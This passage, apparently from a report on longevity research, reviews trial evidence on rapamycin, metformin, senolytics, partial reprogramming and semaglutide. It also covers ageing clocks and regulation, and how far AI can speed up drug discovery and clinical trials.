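The best human results for rapamycin and similar drugs concern the immune system. Lamming describes a trial in which Joan Mannick and colleagues gave people aged 65 and over low doses of everolimus, a close relative of rapamycin, for six weeks. Two weeks after stopping, they responded better to a flu vaccine than people who had taken a placebo. In a second trial, six weeks of treatment with drugs of this type reduced infections. But older adults who took one of these drugs for 16 weeks had fewer laboratory-confirmed respiratory infections, though not fewer illnesses with symptoms.

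The PEARL trial, which Moel, Harinath and colleagues (2025) reported in *Influence of rapamycin on safety and healthspan metrics after one year*, tested rapamycin for a broader set of benefits. People aged 50 to 85 took a weekly capsule containing 5 mg of rapamycin, 10 mg of rapamycin or a placebo. Of the 125 participants, 114 finished. The main measure, fat around the organs, did not change.

Partway through the trial, the researchers learned that their capsules, made by a specialist pharmacy, delivered only about a third as much of the drug to the blood as the commercial version. The effective doses were therefore closer to 1.7 and 3.3 mg. This makes PEARL a weak test of rapamycin at the roughly 3 to 10 mg a week that longevity enthusiasts usually take.

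Some secondary results looked better. Women on the higher dose gained about 6% more lean tissue than women on the placebo, and reported less pain. But that group had only eight women. Emotional well-being scores rose by 5.2 points after 48 weeks in people on 5 mg and by 4.3 points in those on the placebo, so most of that gain probably had nothing to do with the drug.

A benefit found in so few people is, if anything, less likely to be real, although Moel and colleagues argue the opposite. A trial that makes 20 independent comparisons has a 64% chance of at least one statistically significant result even if the drug does nothing, and in small groups these chance results look large. All seven researchers worked for AgelessRx, the online medical company that ran the trial.

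PEARL is more useful as evidence on safety. Six serious medical problems occurred, three of them in the placebo group, and the overall number of side effects was similar in all three groups. Rapamycin users had more stomach and bowel complaints. But treating 75 people for a year cannot reveal rare harms, which healthy people would need to know about if they were to take a drug for decades.

Other rapamycin trials give more reason for caution. When 40 inactive adults took up exercise, those on 6 mg of rapamycin a week could do fewer chair stands after 13 weeks than those on a placebo. After ten people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory problems took 1 mg a day for eight weeks, researchers could not detect the drug in the fluid around their brains.

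Lamming cites an estimate that at least 18,000 Americans take rapamycin in the hope of slowing ageing. The drug is approved for other uses, but American doctors may legally prescribe it for this one. One New York doctor who had treated about 1,500 such patients thought it roughly doubled their risk of bacterial infections. A survey compared 333 users with 172 non-users and found little harm except mouth ulcers, but it probably missed people who had stopped because of side effects. Between 62% and 75% of the users noticed none of the improvements it asked about.

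### Metformin

Metformin has been the leading candidate for a large trial because it is cheap and doctors have prescribed it for decades. Much of the enthusiasm came from a 2014 British study in which people with diabetes who started on metformin seemed to outlive people without diabetes. If that were true, the drug would have more than offset the effect of diabetes, which shortens a 50-year-old's remaining life by about six years.

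Keys, Hallas and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging uncertainty on the anti-aging potential of metformin*, explain how the comparison could have been misleading. The study stopped counting metformin users once they needed a second diabetes drug, so it followed them only while they were doing well. It also compared them with people who never later developed diabetes. People who die early have no time to develop diabetes, so that group included a disproportionate number of early deaths. When researchers repeated the work with Danish records and four methods, metformin users died at 1.5 to 2 times the rate of people without diabetes.

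The best long-term evidence comes from the Diabetes Prevention Program, an American trial of 3,234 people at high risk of diabetes. Over the first 2.8 years, metformin cut new cases of diabetes by 31%, and a programme of diet and exercise cut them by 58%. After 19 to 21 years, 453 participants had died, and the death rate in the metformin group was 0.99 times that in the placebo group. Deaths from cancer and heart disease were no lower either.

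That result rules out a large benefit but not a small one. If deaths were spread evenly across the groups, about 300 occurred in the metformin and placebo groups combined, so few that the trial could have missed a true effect anywhere from a 20% fall in deaths to a 25% rise. Many people in the placebo group also took metformin later, for 2.3 years on average, compared with 10.7 in the metformin group.

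Diet and exercise did better than metformin. *Effect of Lifestyle or Metformin on Claims-Based Multimorbidity* (Salive, Ames and colleagues, 2025) examined insurance records for 1,173 of the participants and counted who had at least two of 15 chronic conditions. The odds were 36% lower in the diet and exercise group than in the placebo group, and no lower in the metformin group. Because 85% of the 1,173 had at least two conditions, the difference in rates was probably small, at about 81% with diet and exercise and 87% with placebo. The difference was narrowly statistically significant.

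TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin) is the trial meant to settle the question. Its planners want to give metformin or a placebo for six years to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 who don't have diabetes. They first discussed it with US regulators in 2015, but metformin is off patent, so no company would earn enough from it to pay for the trial.

TAME would avoid needing tens of thousands of people by counting the first of several events (death, a major heart or circulatory event, cancer or cognitive impairment). Suppose 6% of participants die during the trial but 20% have at least one of these events. With 3,000 people, counting deaths alone could reliably detect only a fall of about a third, while counting all the events could detect a fall of about 20%. The disadvantage is that a drug that prevented only heart attacks and strokes might pass.

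Keys and colleagues think the case for metformin has weakened. The drug did not lengthen the lives of mice in the Interventions Testing Program, and in small trials it reduced some of the benefits that older adults got from exercise. *Metformin Emerges as a Promising Candidate at the Intersection of Aging* (Aging-US, 2026) describes a more hopeful 2026 review, which says researchers still have to work out which people and which outcomes to study. Two trials due to finish between 2028 and 2030 may show whether metformin lowers deaths among people with both heart disease and raised blood sugar.

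### Drugs against senescent cells

Unity Biotechnology, an American company, was the best-known developer of senolytics, drugs that kill senescent cells. In 2020 it reported on a trial of 183 people with painful arthritis of the knee. A single injection into the joint relieved pain no better than a placebo after 12 weeks. Its next drug was an injection for eye damage caused by diabetes. In 2025 that drug missed its main target of matching a standard treatment, and Unity laid off its staff and moved to close down.

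A university trial of 60 postmenopausal women had a similar result. Some took short courses of dasatinib and quercetin, the most widely studied senolytic combination, over 20 weeks, and the rest received no treatment. The drugs did not reduce bone breakdown, the trial's main measure.

These failures are evidence against particular drugs in particular tissues. Unity injected its drugs into a knee or an eye, so its trials could not have shown whether clearing senescent cells throughout the body slows ageing. But these trials were supposed to be the easy cases, because the problem was local, the dose was high and the effect could be measured quickly.

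### The first partial reprogramming trial

In April 2026, an ophthalmologist in Glendale, California, injected a treatment called ER-100 into the left eye of a man in his early seventies, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). The man had advanced glaucoma, which destroys the nerve cells connecting the eye to the brain. Life Biosciences (2026), the company that makes ER-100, announced the first treatment in June.

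Like the gene therapy that lengthened old mice's lives, ER-100 uses a virus to deliver the genes for three Yamanaka factors. The genes stay off until the patient takes doxycycline, which the trial's participants do daily for eight weeks. The eye is a sensible place to start because it is largely sealed off from the rest of the body and its nerve cells do not divide, which should reduce the risk of tumours.

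Life Biosciences has published results for the first three patients, all with glaucoma, from 56 days after the injection. None had a serious side effect, and an independent safety board recommended tripling the dose for the next group. In two of the three, sensitivity to faint light improved by more than 4 decibels at 28% or more of the points in a standard visual field test. The company presented the findings to American eye doctors in October (Park, 2026, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*).

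The safety result is encouraging, but the improvement in vision is weak evidence that the treatment works. The trial has no placebo group, and both doctors and patients know who has been treated. Scores on visual field tests also tend to improve with practice, and in damaged eyes they vary a lot from day to day, which three patients are too few to average out.

The trial will include 18 people and follow them for up to five years, until 2032, according to a copy of its official record on Tundra Space. Complete success would show that partial reprogramming can work safely in one human tissue, but it would not raise life expectancy directly, because glaucoma does not kill people. Slowing ageing throughout the body would mean delivering the genes to the heart, blood vessels, brain and other organs, including some whose cells divide quickly. The company has so far tested the approach for liver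 disease only in mice.

### Drugs that do lower deaths

The strongest results on survival come from drugs for common diseases. In the SELECT trial, published in 2023, 17,604 people aged 45 or over received weekly injections of either semaglutide, a weight-loss and diabetes drug, or a placebo. All had heart or circulatory disease and were overweight or obese, but did not have diabetes. After an average of 40 months, 4.3% of the semaglutide group had died from any cause, against 5.2% of the placebo group. The death rate was 19% lower with semaglutide, or one fewer death for every 106 people treated. In FLOW, a trial in people with diabetes and kidney disease, semaglutide lowered deaths by 20%.

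Supporters of the idea that semaglutide slows ageing point to the SELECT trial, in which deaths from causes other than heart and circulatory disease fell at least as much as deaths from those diseases, and fewer people died of infections. A drug that only unblocked arteries would not be expected to have these effects.

A simpler explanation is that obesity raises the risk of many diseases, so reducing it lowers many risks at once. SELECT does not show whether the drug would help someone who is lean and healthy. Treating blood pressure has improved survival as much, though few people describe blood pressure pills as anti-ageing drugs. In the SPRINT trial of 9,361 Americans, aiming for a lower blood pressure than usual cut deaths by 27% in just over three years.

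A three-year trial can hardly test whether semaglutide slows ageing in the Gompertz sense. If the drug cut death rates by 19% at every age for everyone, it would add about two years to life expectancy in the worked example and leave the rate of ageing unchanged. Semaglutide is therefore best seen as a large step in the kind of progress that has raised life expectancy so far.

### How ageing clocks work

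Because deaths take a long time to accumulate, many researchers hope to measure ageing directly with ageing clocks, statistical models that estimate biological age. The best-known clocks use DNA methylation, chemical marks on DNA that change with age. Researchers measure the share of cells that carry a mark at thousands of places on the DNA, then use a computer to find the places and weights that best predict a chosen target.

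Suppose a clock used only two places and calculated biological age as 10 + 80 × (share of cells marked at the first place) − 40 × (share marked at the second). Someone with shares of 75% and 25% would have a biological age of 10 + 60 − 10 = 60. If that person were 55, their biological age would be five years above their calendar age. Steve Horvath's 2013 clock, the first to work across most human tissues, uses 353 places and is typically within about four years of a person's real age.

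A clock that predicted calendar age perfectly would give no more information than a birth certificate, so later clocks estimate other things. PhenoAge estimates a score of the risk of death based on blood tests, and GrimAge estimates the time until death. DunedinPACE estimates the speed at which 19 measures of health worsened over two decades in about 1,000 New Zealanders born in the same year. Among people of the same calendar age, those whose GrimAge is well above it die sooner on average.

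The clocks often disagree because they were trained to predict different things. Blood samples from CALERIE showed that two years of eating less slowed DunedinPACE by 2% to 3% but did not change PhenoAge or GrimAge. The researchers equated the slowdown with a 10% to 15% lower risk of death, which would add one to one and a half years of life. This estimate relies on only one of the three clocks and assumes that slowing it has the same effect as being born with a slow one.

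Measurement error adds to the disagreement, because some clocks can give ages several years apart when the same blood sample is tested twice. In PEARL, Moel and colleagues ran ageing tests on only 24 people across three groups and found no meaningful difference, which is very weak evidence either way.

### What a clock would have to prove

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that regulators accept in place of an outcome that takes longer to observe. Blood pressure is one, because many different drugs that lower it also prevent strokes. Keys and colleagues conclude that ageing biomarkers do not yet meet this standard and should be treated as exploratory for now. An ageing clock must not only predict death but also measure something on the path between the treatment and longer life, so that changing it changes survival.

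The heart drug torcetrapib is a warning that improving a marker of health may not lengthen life. People with high levels of HDL, or "good", cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, and torcetrapib raised HDL by more than 70%. But in a trial of about 15,000 people that ended in 2006, those taking it died at a higher rate than those who were not.

To become a surrogate, a clock would first have to give consistent results across laboratories and predict death in people whose data were not used to build it. Several treatments that act in different ways would then have to improve the clock's readings and lower deaths by roughly the amount the clock predicted. That last step requires large survival trials, which clocks are meant to replace. Using stored blood from finished trials such as SELECT or SPRINT could save much of the time, but a clock that works for blood pressure drugs might still fail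 for rapamycin.

### Regulators and funders

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs for specific diseases and conditions, and has not approved any drug for ageing in people. Companies therefore target a disease of old age, as Life Biosciences did with glaucoma. The FDA can approve a drug early based on a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, and then require a further trial to confirm that benefit. It has not accepted any ageing clock as such a surrogate. TAME's planners hope that a successful trial would establish a way to approve drugs that delay several diseases at once.

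The agency has gone further with pets than with people. It has conditionally approved a form of rapamycin for cats with early heart muscle disease. In February 2025 it accepted that a drug from the company Loyal had a reasonable expectation of extending older dogs' lives, which is one step towards conditional approval. Dogs' lives are short enough for a company to test this claim within a few years.

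Public and private funders are mostly paying for faster measurements. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, set up the PROSPR programme in 2024 to find markers of healthy ageing that respond to treatment within a few years. The XPRIZE Foundation is offering $101 million in a contest for treatments that restore at least ten years of lost muscle, brain and immune function in older people after a year or less. Such improvements would be valuable in themselves, and a trial could detect them with hundreds of people, but showing that they also lengthen life would still require counting deaths.

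## How much AI can speed up medical progress

Even if a drug can slow ageing in people, someone has to find it and show that it works. For an ordinary drug, this can take more than 12 years and costs $2.6 billion on average, according to *From Patterns to Pills*, a review of computing in drug design. AI has already made the work of the first few years much faster, but so far it has done little to speed up the trials in people, which take most of the remaining time.

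### From a target to an approved drug

Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, and check that changing its activity would help patients. They then look for molecules that attach to the target. *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* describes the next step as a cycle in which chemists design a slightly better molecule, make it, test it and start again. Researchers test the best candidate for safety in cells and animals before giving it to people.

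Trials in people have three phases. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 tests the drug in up to several hundred patients to look for signs that it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. The success rates in the table come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* and cover 2014 to 2023. The phase lengths are American regulators' figures, taken from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

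| Stage | Typical length | Share of drugs that pass | What AI does now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and a molecule | 4 to 5 years | – | Searches genetic and molecular data for targets, designs molecules, predicts how tightly they bind and whether they are toxic |
| Phase 1 | Several months | 47% | Helps to set up trials and process their data |
| Phase 2 | Several months to 2 years | 28% | The same, and helps to choose which patients to test |
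| Phase 3 | 1 to 4 years | 55% | The same, and helps hospitals find suitable patients |
| Regulator's review | 6 to 12 months | 92% | Helps to prepare and check documents |

Multiplying the four success rates gives 6.7%, so about 15 drugs have to enter trials for each one that reaches patients. Phase 2 is the hardest step because it is usually the first test of whether a drug works against the disease. A safe drug that reliably hits its target can still fail there because the target mattered less than researchers thought.

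The phases add up to about seven years at most, but drugs that finished clinical development in 2025 took an average of 10 years, up from 8.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Recruiting patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. The gaps between trials, when companies decide whether to go on, also grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). AI was spreading through the industry while these delays grew, so it has not yet made drug development faster overall.

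### How much time faster discovery saves

Suppose a drug takes 12 years, four for discovery and eight for trials and approval. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, those four years shrink to 0.4 and the total falls to 8.4 years. Even instant discovery would leave eight years. To make the whole process ten times faster, AI would also have to cut the eight years of trials and approval to about ten months.

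AI could help much more by choosing drugs that are more likely to work or by shortening trials. Each row of the next table adds one improvement to the row above.

| Improvement | Years from start to approval | Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6.7 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| Phase 1 success rises from 47% to 85% | 8.4 | 12 |
| Phase 2 success doubles to 56% | 8.4 | 24 |
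| Trials and approval take half as long | 4.4 | 24 |

Faster discovery brings every later treatment forward by 3.6 years, a one-time gain. If medicine adds 0.2 years to life expectancy each year, that is worth about 0.7 years in total. Higher success rates increase the number of new drugs every year. If the annual gain in life expectancy rose in proportion to the number of new drugs, which is optimistic, going from 6.7 approvals to 24 would raise it from 0.2 years to about 0.7.

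Shorter trials also let researchers start on the next drug sooner, because they often need the result of one trial to design it. In fifty years, they could complete four rounds of 12 years, five of 8.4 years or eleven of 4.4 years.

A drug project that starts in January 2027 and takes 8.4 years will end in mid-2035. Unless trials get much shorter, most of the new drugs that could affect death rates by 2036 are already in development, which matters a lot for forecasts of very long lives within ten years.

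*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to laboratory research. It takes the time AI can shorten, divides it by a speed-up factor, and adds the time nothing can shorten, such as the time cells take to grow. Its example is a three-year project with 24 months of thinking, reading and writing, nine months of ordinary lab work and three months of waiting for biological processes.

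If AI doubles the speed of everything except the waiting, the project takes 19.5 months instead of 36. If it makes the thinking 100 times faster and the lab work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, three of which are waiting, so it is ten times faster overall. The gain is much smaller if the waiting is longer. With 36 months of waiting, as in an experiment that follows mice until they die, the same speed-ups would cut the project from 69 months to 37.

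The factors of 100 and 25 come from single tasks under good conditions. One AI system wrote encyclopedia-style science articles in about eight minutes each, while human editors said they needed 10 to 40 hours. A robotic chemistry system was only 1.7 times as fast as people. Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated that in 2025 AI could make whole projects about twice as fast.

Eight senior biomedical researchers also compared these figures with projects they had led. Seven thought the extreme factors were much too high for running experiments and for coming up with hypotheses. More of them accepted such factors for paperwork and publishing. The sample is tiny, and AI has improved a great deal since they answered. Their doubts about running experiments are more convincing today than their doubts about hypotheses, because AI can now produce ideas far faster than laboratories can test them.

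Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats checking AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science. This is to be expected if AI speeds up thinking but not testing, because untested ideas then pile up.

### Rentosertib, the furthest along

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best test so far of how much time AI saves. The disease slowly stiffens the lungs with scar tissue, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to rank possible drug targets and, at the end of 2019, picked a little-studied protein called TNIK. Another of its AI systems designed a molecule to block it.

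AI helped find a molecule to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, in 18 months, and the first tests in people were complete 30 months after the search for a target began, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. Finding a molecule usually takes four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, so AI seems to have saved about three years.

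The Phase 2a trial, a small, early form of Phase 2, gave 54 patients one of three doses and 17 a placebo. After 12 weeks, patients on 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less (PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*). This is promising in a disease that normally only gets worse, but only 18 patients were on that dose, and 12 weeks is a short time in an illness that lasts years. Singling out one of three dose groups also makes a good result by chance more likely.

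The Phase 3 trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, and Insilico gave the first patient a dose in September 2026. According to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), the company expects to recruit the last patient in November 2028, have results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030, almost eleven years after it chose the target. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI gets a project to a candidate drug in 9 to 18 months, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic".

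Recruitment explains much of the delay. It will take 26 months, while each patient takes the drug for 12. About 50 hospitals are taking part, so each has to find a suitable patient only once every four months. Biology sets only the 12 months of treatment. If Insilico could recruit everyone in three months, it would have its results almost two years earlier.

Zhavoronkov ultimately wants to treat ageing. Insilico looks for targets linked to ageing clocks, and he thinks TNIK could matter in more than 60 diseases. "It looks like a longevity target to us," he said, adding that proving it would take several experiments. The Phase 3 trial will collect data on patients' proteins that may show which other diseases are worth testing the drug on. Those data will not be complete until about 2029, so even this unusually advanced project could not show before the 2030s whether targeting TNIK slows ageing.

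### How other AI-discovered drugs have done

No AI-discovered drug had won full American approval by October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment that regulators are expected to decide on in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-discovered is debatable, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. AIAIAI.FYI notes that there is no agreed standard for the term.

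Enough drugs have entered trials to give early success rates:

| Source | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All drugs, 2014–2023 (Norstella) | 47% | 28% |
| AI-discovered molecules (2024 analysis) | 80–90% | about 40% |
| AI-enabled drugs at small companies, last three years (IQVIA Institute) | 75% | same as other small companies |

The middle row comes from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, which covered companies built around AI. The last row comes from Roland (2026), *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. Roland adds that there are still too few Phase 3 results to analyse.

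AI-designed molecules evidently do well in Phase 1, where the main hurdle is safety. Their 40% success rate in Phase 2 is higher than Norstella's usual rate of 28%, but about the same as the usual rate in the 2024 analysis. Published rates vary this much because analysts count different drugs and define success differently. Roland's comparison of companies of similar size is the fairest, and it shows no difference in Phase 2.

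The Phase 1 advantage is still worth having. If AI were just pushing weak drugs through Phase 1, more of them would fail in Phase 2, and Roland finds no sign of that. If Phase 1 success rose to 85% and nothing else changed, approvals per 100 drugs would nearly double, as in the table of improvements.

Part of the advantage may come from the choice of project. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the argument that most AI-derived drugs have well-understood targets, where safety problems are rarer anyway. Roland's data are consistent with this, since the largest group of programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target and a smaller group used it to find the target. Because people chose most of the targets, an ordinary Phase 2 record is also weak evidence that AI can't choose better ones.

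The sample is small, and there have been some bad failures. Of 75 AI-discovered molecules that entered trials from 2015, 67 were still in trials in 2023. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial. The software company Schrödinger stopped testing a cancer drug in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, according to IntuitionLabs.

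### Better tools that have not reached patients

Isomorphic Labs has the most funding. Demis Hassabis founded the company within Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2021 to turn AlphaFold's protein predictions into medicines. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) puts its total funding at $7.7 billion, including $5 billion raised in November 2026. *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the pharmaceutical company MSD agreed in the same month to combine its cancer data with Isomorphic's software.

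The software has improved quickly. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced a system more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how small molecules fit into proteins. It also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, which helps chemists decide which molecules to make. In November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive results from laboratory and animal work on cancer and immune diseases, but it has not yet started a trial in people. Five years without a trial is about normal for drug discovery. Isomorphic spent much of that time building its tools, so its next few drugs will be a better measure of how fast the tools are.

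AI has also contributed to partial reprogramming, the attempt to return old cells to a younger state. In August 2025, OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing, announced that a small OpenAI protein model had redesigned two of the four Yamanaka factors. In laboratory dishes, the new versions raised markers of reprogramming to more than 50 times the level reached with the natural proteins.

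That is impressive protein design, because biologists had worked with these factors for almost two decades. It is less clear how much the new proteins help against ageing. Reprogramming that goes too far can cause tumours, so a stronger protein needs tighter control. A company would still have to show that the proteins are safe in animals before starting phase 1 trials.

### Why optimists expect trials to get faster

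Optimists agree that trials are the bottleneck, but expect AI to change them. Amodei predicts that medicines will soon work "really well out of the blue", and in *Policy on AI Exponential* (2026) he asks for regulators to fast-track them. A very effective drug does need a much smaller trial. When a trial measures something like lung function, the usual formula is

patients per group = 16 / d²

where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal spread between patients (the standard deviation). Doubling the effect cuts the number of patients to a quarter. The next table assumes two equal groups, recruitment at rentosertib's pace of about 12 patients a month and a year of treatment.

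| Effect (d) | Patients needed | Months of recruitment | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 512 | 43 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 11 | 23 |
| 1 | 32 | 3 | 15 |

A drug four times as effective can be tested on one-sixteenth as many patients, in a little over a quarter of the time. Making it more effective than that saves almost no further time, because each patient still has to take it for a year.

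Small trials also miss side effects. If a drug seriously harms one person in 100, a trial that gives it to 16 people has an 85% chance of producing no cases. That risk may be acceptable for a dying cancer patient, but not for healthy people taking a drug against ageing.

AI could get part of the same benefit by picking the right patients. Suppose a drug has an effect size of 1 in the 30% of patients who respond and no effect in the rest. The average effect is 0.3, so a trial needs about 11 times as many people as it would if doctors could tell in advance who would respond. *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, a March 2026 essay by Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, mentions the same problem. Such a drug may fail its trial and never reach the people it would have helped.

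Companies can also test many drugs at once. If each drug that enters trials has a 6.7% chance of approval and their failures are independent, ten drugs have a 50% chance of producing at least one success and 30 have an 88% chance. Thirty drugs aimed at the same mistaken target will all fail, so AI would have to suggest different ideas as well as more of them. Parallel trials also need more money and patients. The trials for a cancer drug cost $671 million on average, counting failures, according to the review of AI in cancer research.

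Simulation could replace some experiments. If a computer model could predict how a liver would handle a new molecule, companies would need fewer animal tests and perhaps fewer trial patients. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law institute at Harvard, supports using such models to decide which trials are necessary. It also calls for developers to test the models against what happens to real patients, since agreement between two models proves little. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately leave simulation out of their estimates, so their figures are too low if it works.

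Finally, most forecasters have underestimated AI in recent years, and it would be strange to assume that biology is an exception. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* reports that in July 2021 DeepMind published predicted shapes for every protein in the human body, when researchers had completed about half of that task in 50 years. In 2026 AI proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

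### What critics think is missing

Critics reply that those successes came in fields with good data or quick checks, and that medicine has neither. A computer can check a mathematical proof in minutes. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a large, clean collection of protein shapes that scientists had measured over generations. Researchers also already had ways to test its answers. Javorsky argues that AI does best where the rules are complete, success is easy to define and feedback is instant.

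No comparable collection exists for cancer or ageing. Zhou (2026), who runs the Cancer Research Institute, writes in *AI can unlock cancer's complexities* that most cancer research still happens laboratory by laboratory and dataset by dataset. The chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in Transformer, says that researchers have "piles and piles of data" but don't know whether anyone can clean it up. Some of it was never in usable form, because scientists wrote measurements in paper notebooks or didn't record the conditions that mattered. Measuring everything inside a cell kills it, so nobody can watch the same cell change afterwards.

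Biologists also lack a working model of a cell. Niko McCarty, a science writer who replied to Amodei's 2024 essay, points out that nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene moved into *E. coli*, the best-studied bacterium, will make a working protein. His *Levers for Biological Progress* also describes an experiment in which scientists deleted an important gene, *Akt1*, in mice. About 40% died soon after birth and the rest seemed normal, apparently because other proteins took over the missing one's job. A drug that blocks one protein can fail for the same reason.

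The substitutes researchers use for patients, such as mice, are poor too. Javorsky writes that 97% of cures in mice fail in people, and that up to 70% of biomedical findings do not hold up when others repeat the experiments. An AI that learns from the published literature will also learn the mistakes in it.

Javorsky also estimates that simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe, even with the whole Earth covered in AI chips. But a useful model of the body could learn shortcuts from examples, as AlphaFold did to predict protein structures without calculating how every atom moves during folding. The main obstacle is that such a model would need examples from living bodies over years, which biologists lack.

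Collecting biological data takes time because human cells divide only about once a day and Alzheimer's disease develops over decades. Jacob Kimmel, who co-founded the longevity company NewLimit, says there is no practical way to scale up measurements of how long primates live. He also says robots still struggle with biology research. According to Transformer, it will take years, if not decades, to build machines that can handle newborn mice. McCarty describes a project that failed for six months until researchers found that a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. A robot doing the research would have to detect that kind of problem itself.

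Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, responds to Amodei's argument by pointing out that raising the odds that a drug works doesn't shorten the trial needed to prove it. A drug with a 90% chance of a modest effect needs as many trial patients as one with a 10% chance of the same effect. Only a larger effect, or an outcome that is quicker to measure, makes the trial smaller or shorter. Teslo wants many more early trials in people, so that researchers learn sooner. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that trials would remain necessary even if most drugs worked, because they also teach researchers about the disease.

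AI could help find a blood test that predicts survival, so that researchers would not have to wait years for trial results. But, as with ageing clocks, they would first need long trials to train the AI and check the test.

Pharmaceutical companies are also cautious. *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that David Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, finds AI "not particularly good" at solving problems in biology and chemistry. That was in March 2026, before the newest models, and he may have been thinking more of general chatbots than of specialised systems such as Isomorphic's.

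### Is intelligence the bottleneck?

Javorsky's central claim is that medicine isn't held back by a lack of intelligence. The essay's main evidence is that medical knowledge once doubled every 50 years and, on some estimates, every 73 days by 2020, yet cancer deaths and drug approvals hardly changed. This evidence is weak because the doubling measures how much researchers publish, which is a poor guide to how well they understand a disease, and because American cancer death rates have been falling for decades.

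The essay is more convincing about obstacles outside the laboratory. Halicin, an antibiotic that AI helped to discover, performed well in tests in 2020, but patients still can't get it because antibiotics make little money, and more intelligence would not change that. Javorsky works for an organization that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, which is a motive to play down the benefits, but that doesn't affect the halicin example.

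Javorsky's own list of the ten main obstacles undermines the central claim. It includes measuring healthy people in enough detail to define disease, finding biomarkers that give quick answers and building better laboratory models of disease. These are scientific problems that clever researchers would make progress on. McCarty also expects AI to speed up biology, and suggests ways to remove the delays, such as cheaper DNA and bacteria that divide every 9.4 minutes instead of every 20. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about $0.10 by the time he wrote, but it had stopped falling around 2020.

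Optimists and critics therefore disagree less about the science than their slogans suggest. Both think that biology needs better data, faster experiments and quicker ways to judge a treatment. Optimists expect AI to supply most of these within a few years, while critics expect laboratories, hospitals and regulators to limit the pace. Rentosertib supports the critics so far, since the AI part of its development took 18 months and the rest will take about nine years.

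### What would settle the argument

Several results due by about 2030 should show which side is closer to the truth.

| What to watch | Good sign for optimists | Good sign for critics |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 success of AI-discovered drugs | Rises well above 40%, especially for targets that AI chose | Stays near the rate for other drugs |
| Rentosertib's Phase 3 results, due December 2029 | Lungs still work better after 52 weeks | The early benefit shrinks or disappears |
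| Average length of clinical development | Falls well below the 8.9 years of 2024 | Stays near 10 years |
| Isomorphic Labs' first trials | Several drugs pass Phase 2 in quick succession | They fail as often as anyone else's |
| Computer models of disease | Correctly predict trial results before they are known | Only explain results afterwards |

The Phase 2 success rate is the most informative measure, because it has the largest effect on how many treatments reach patients. It can also be measured fairly soon. If the usual rate is 40% and AI raised it to 60%, about 50 completed trials would be enough to detect the difference. Approval of zasocitinib in 2027 would attract far more attention but be much weaker evidence, since it is one drug and its link to AI is disputed.

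The best test of simulation would be whether it can predict trial results. A company could publish its model's forecasts for 50 trials before any of them finished, and anyone could then count how many were right. If the model did much better than experts, regulators would have a good reason to let it replace some tests. For drugs against ageing, though, no trial has succeeded yet, so such a model would have no successes to learn from.

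## How a working treatment would change national averages

If a treatment that targets aging worked, the year life expectancy passed 100 would depend on the treatment's effect on the body, how many people took it and how long they would have lived without it.

### Slowing ageing or reversing it

Suppose two safe treatments were available to everyone aged 30 or over. The first slows ageing by a quarter from the day someone starts taking it, but repairs nothing. An 80-year-old who starts it gets no immediate benefit, but at 100 has the death rate of a 95-year-old. The second makes the body ten years younger once, and ageing then continues at its usual speed. Under the Gompertz law, that immediately cuts death rates by 63% (1 − e^(−1)).

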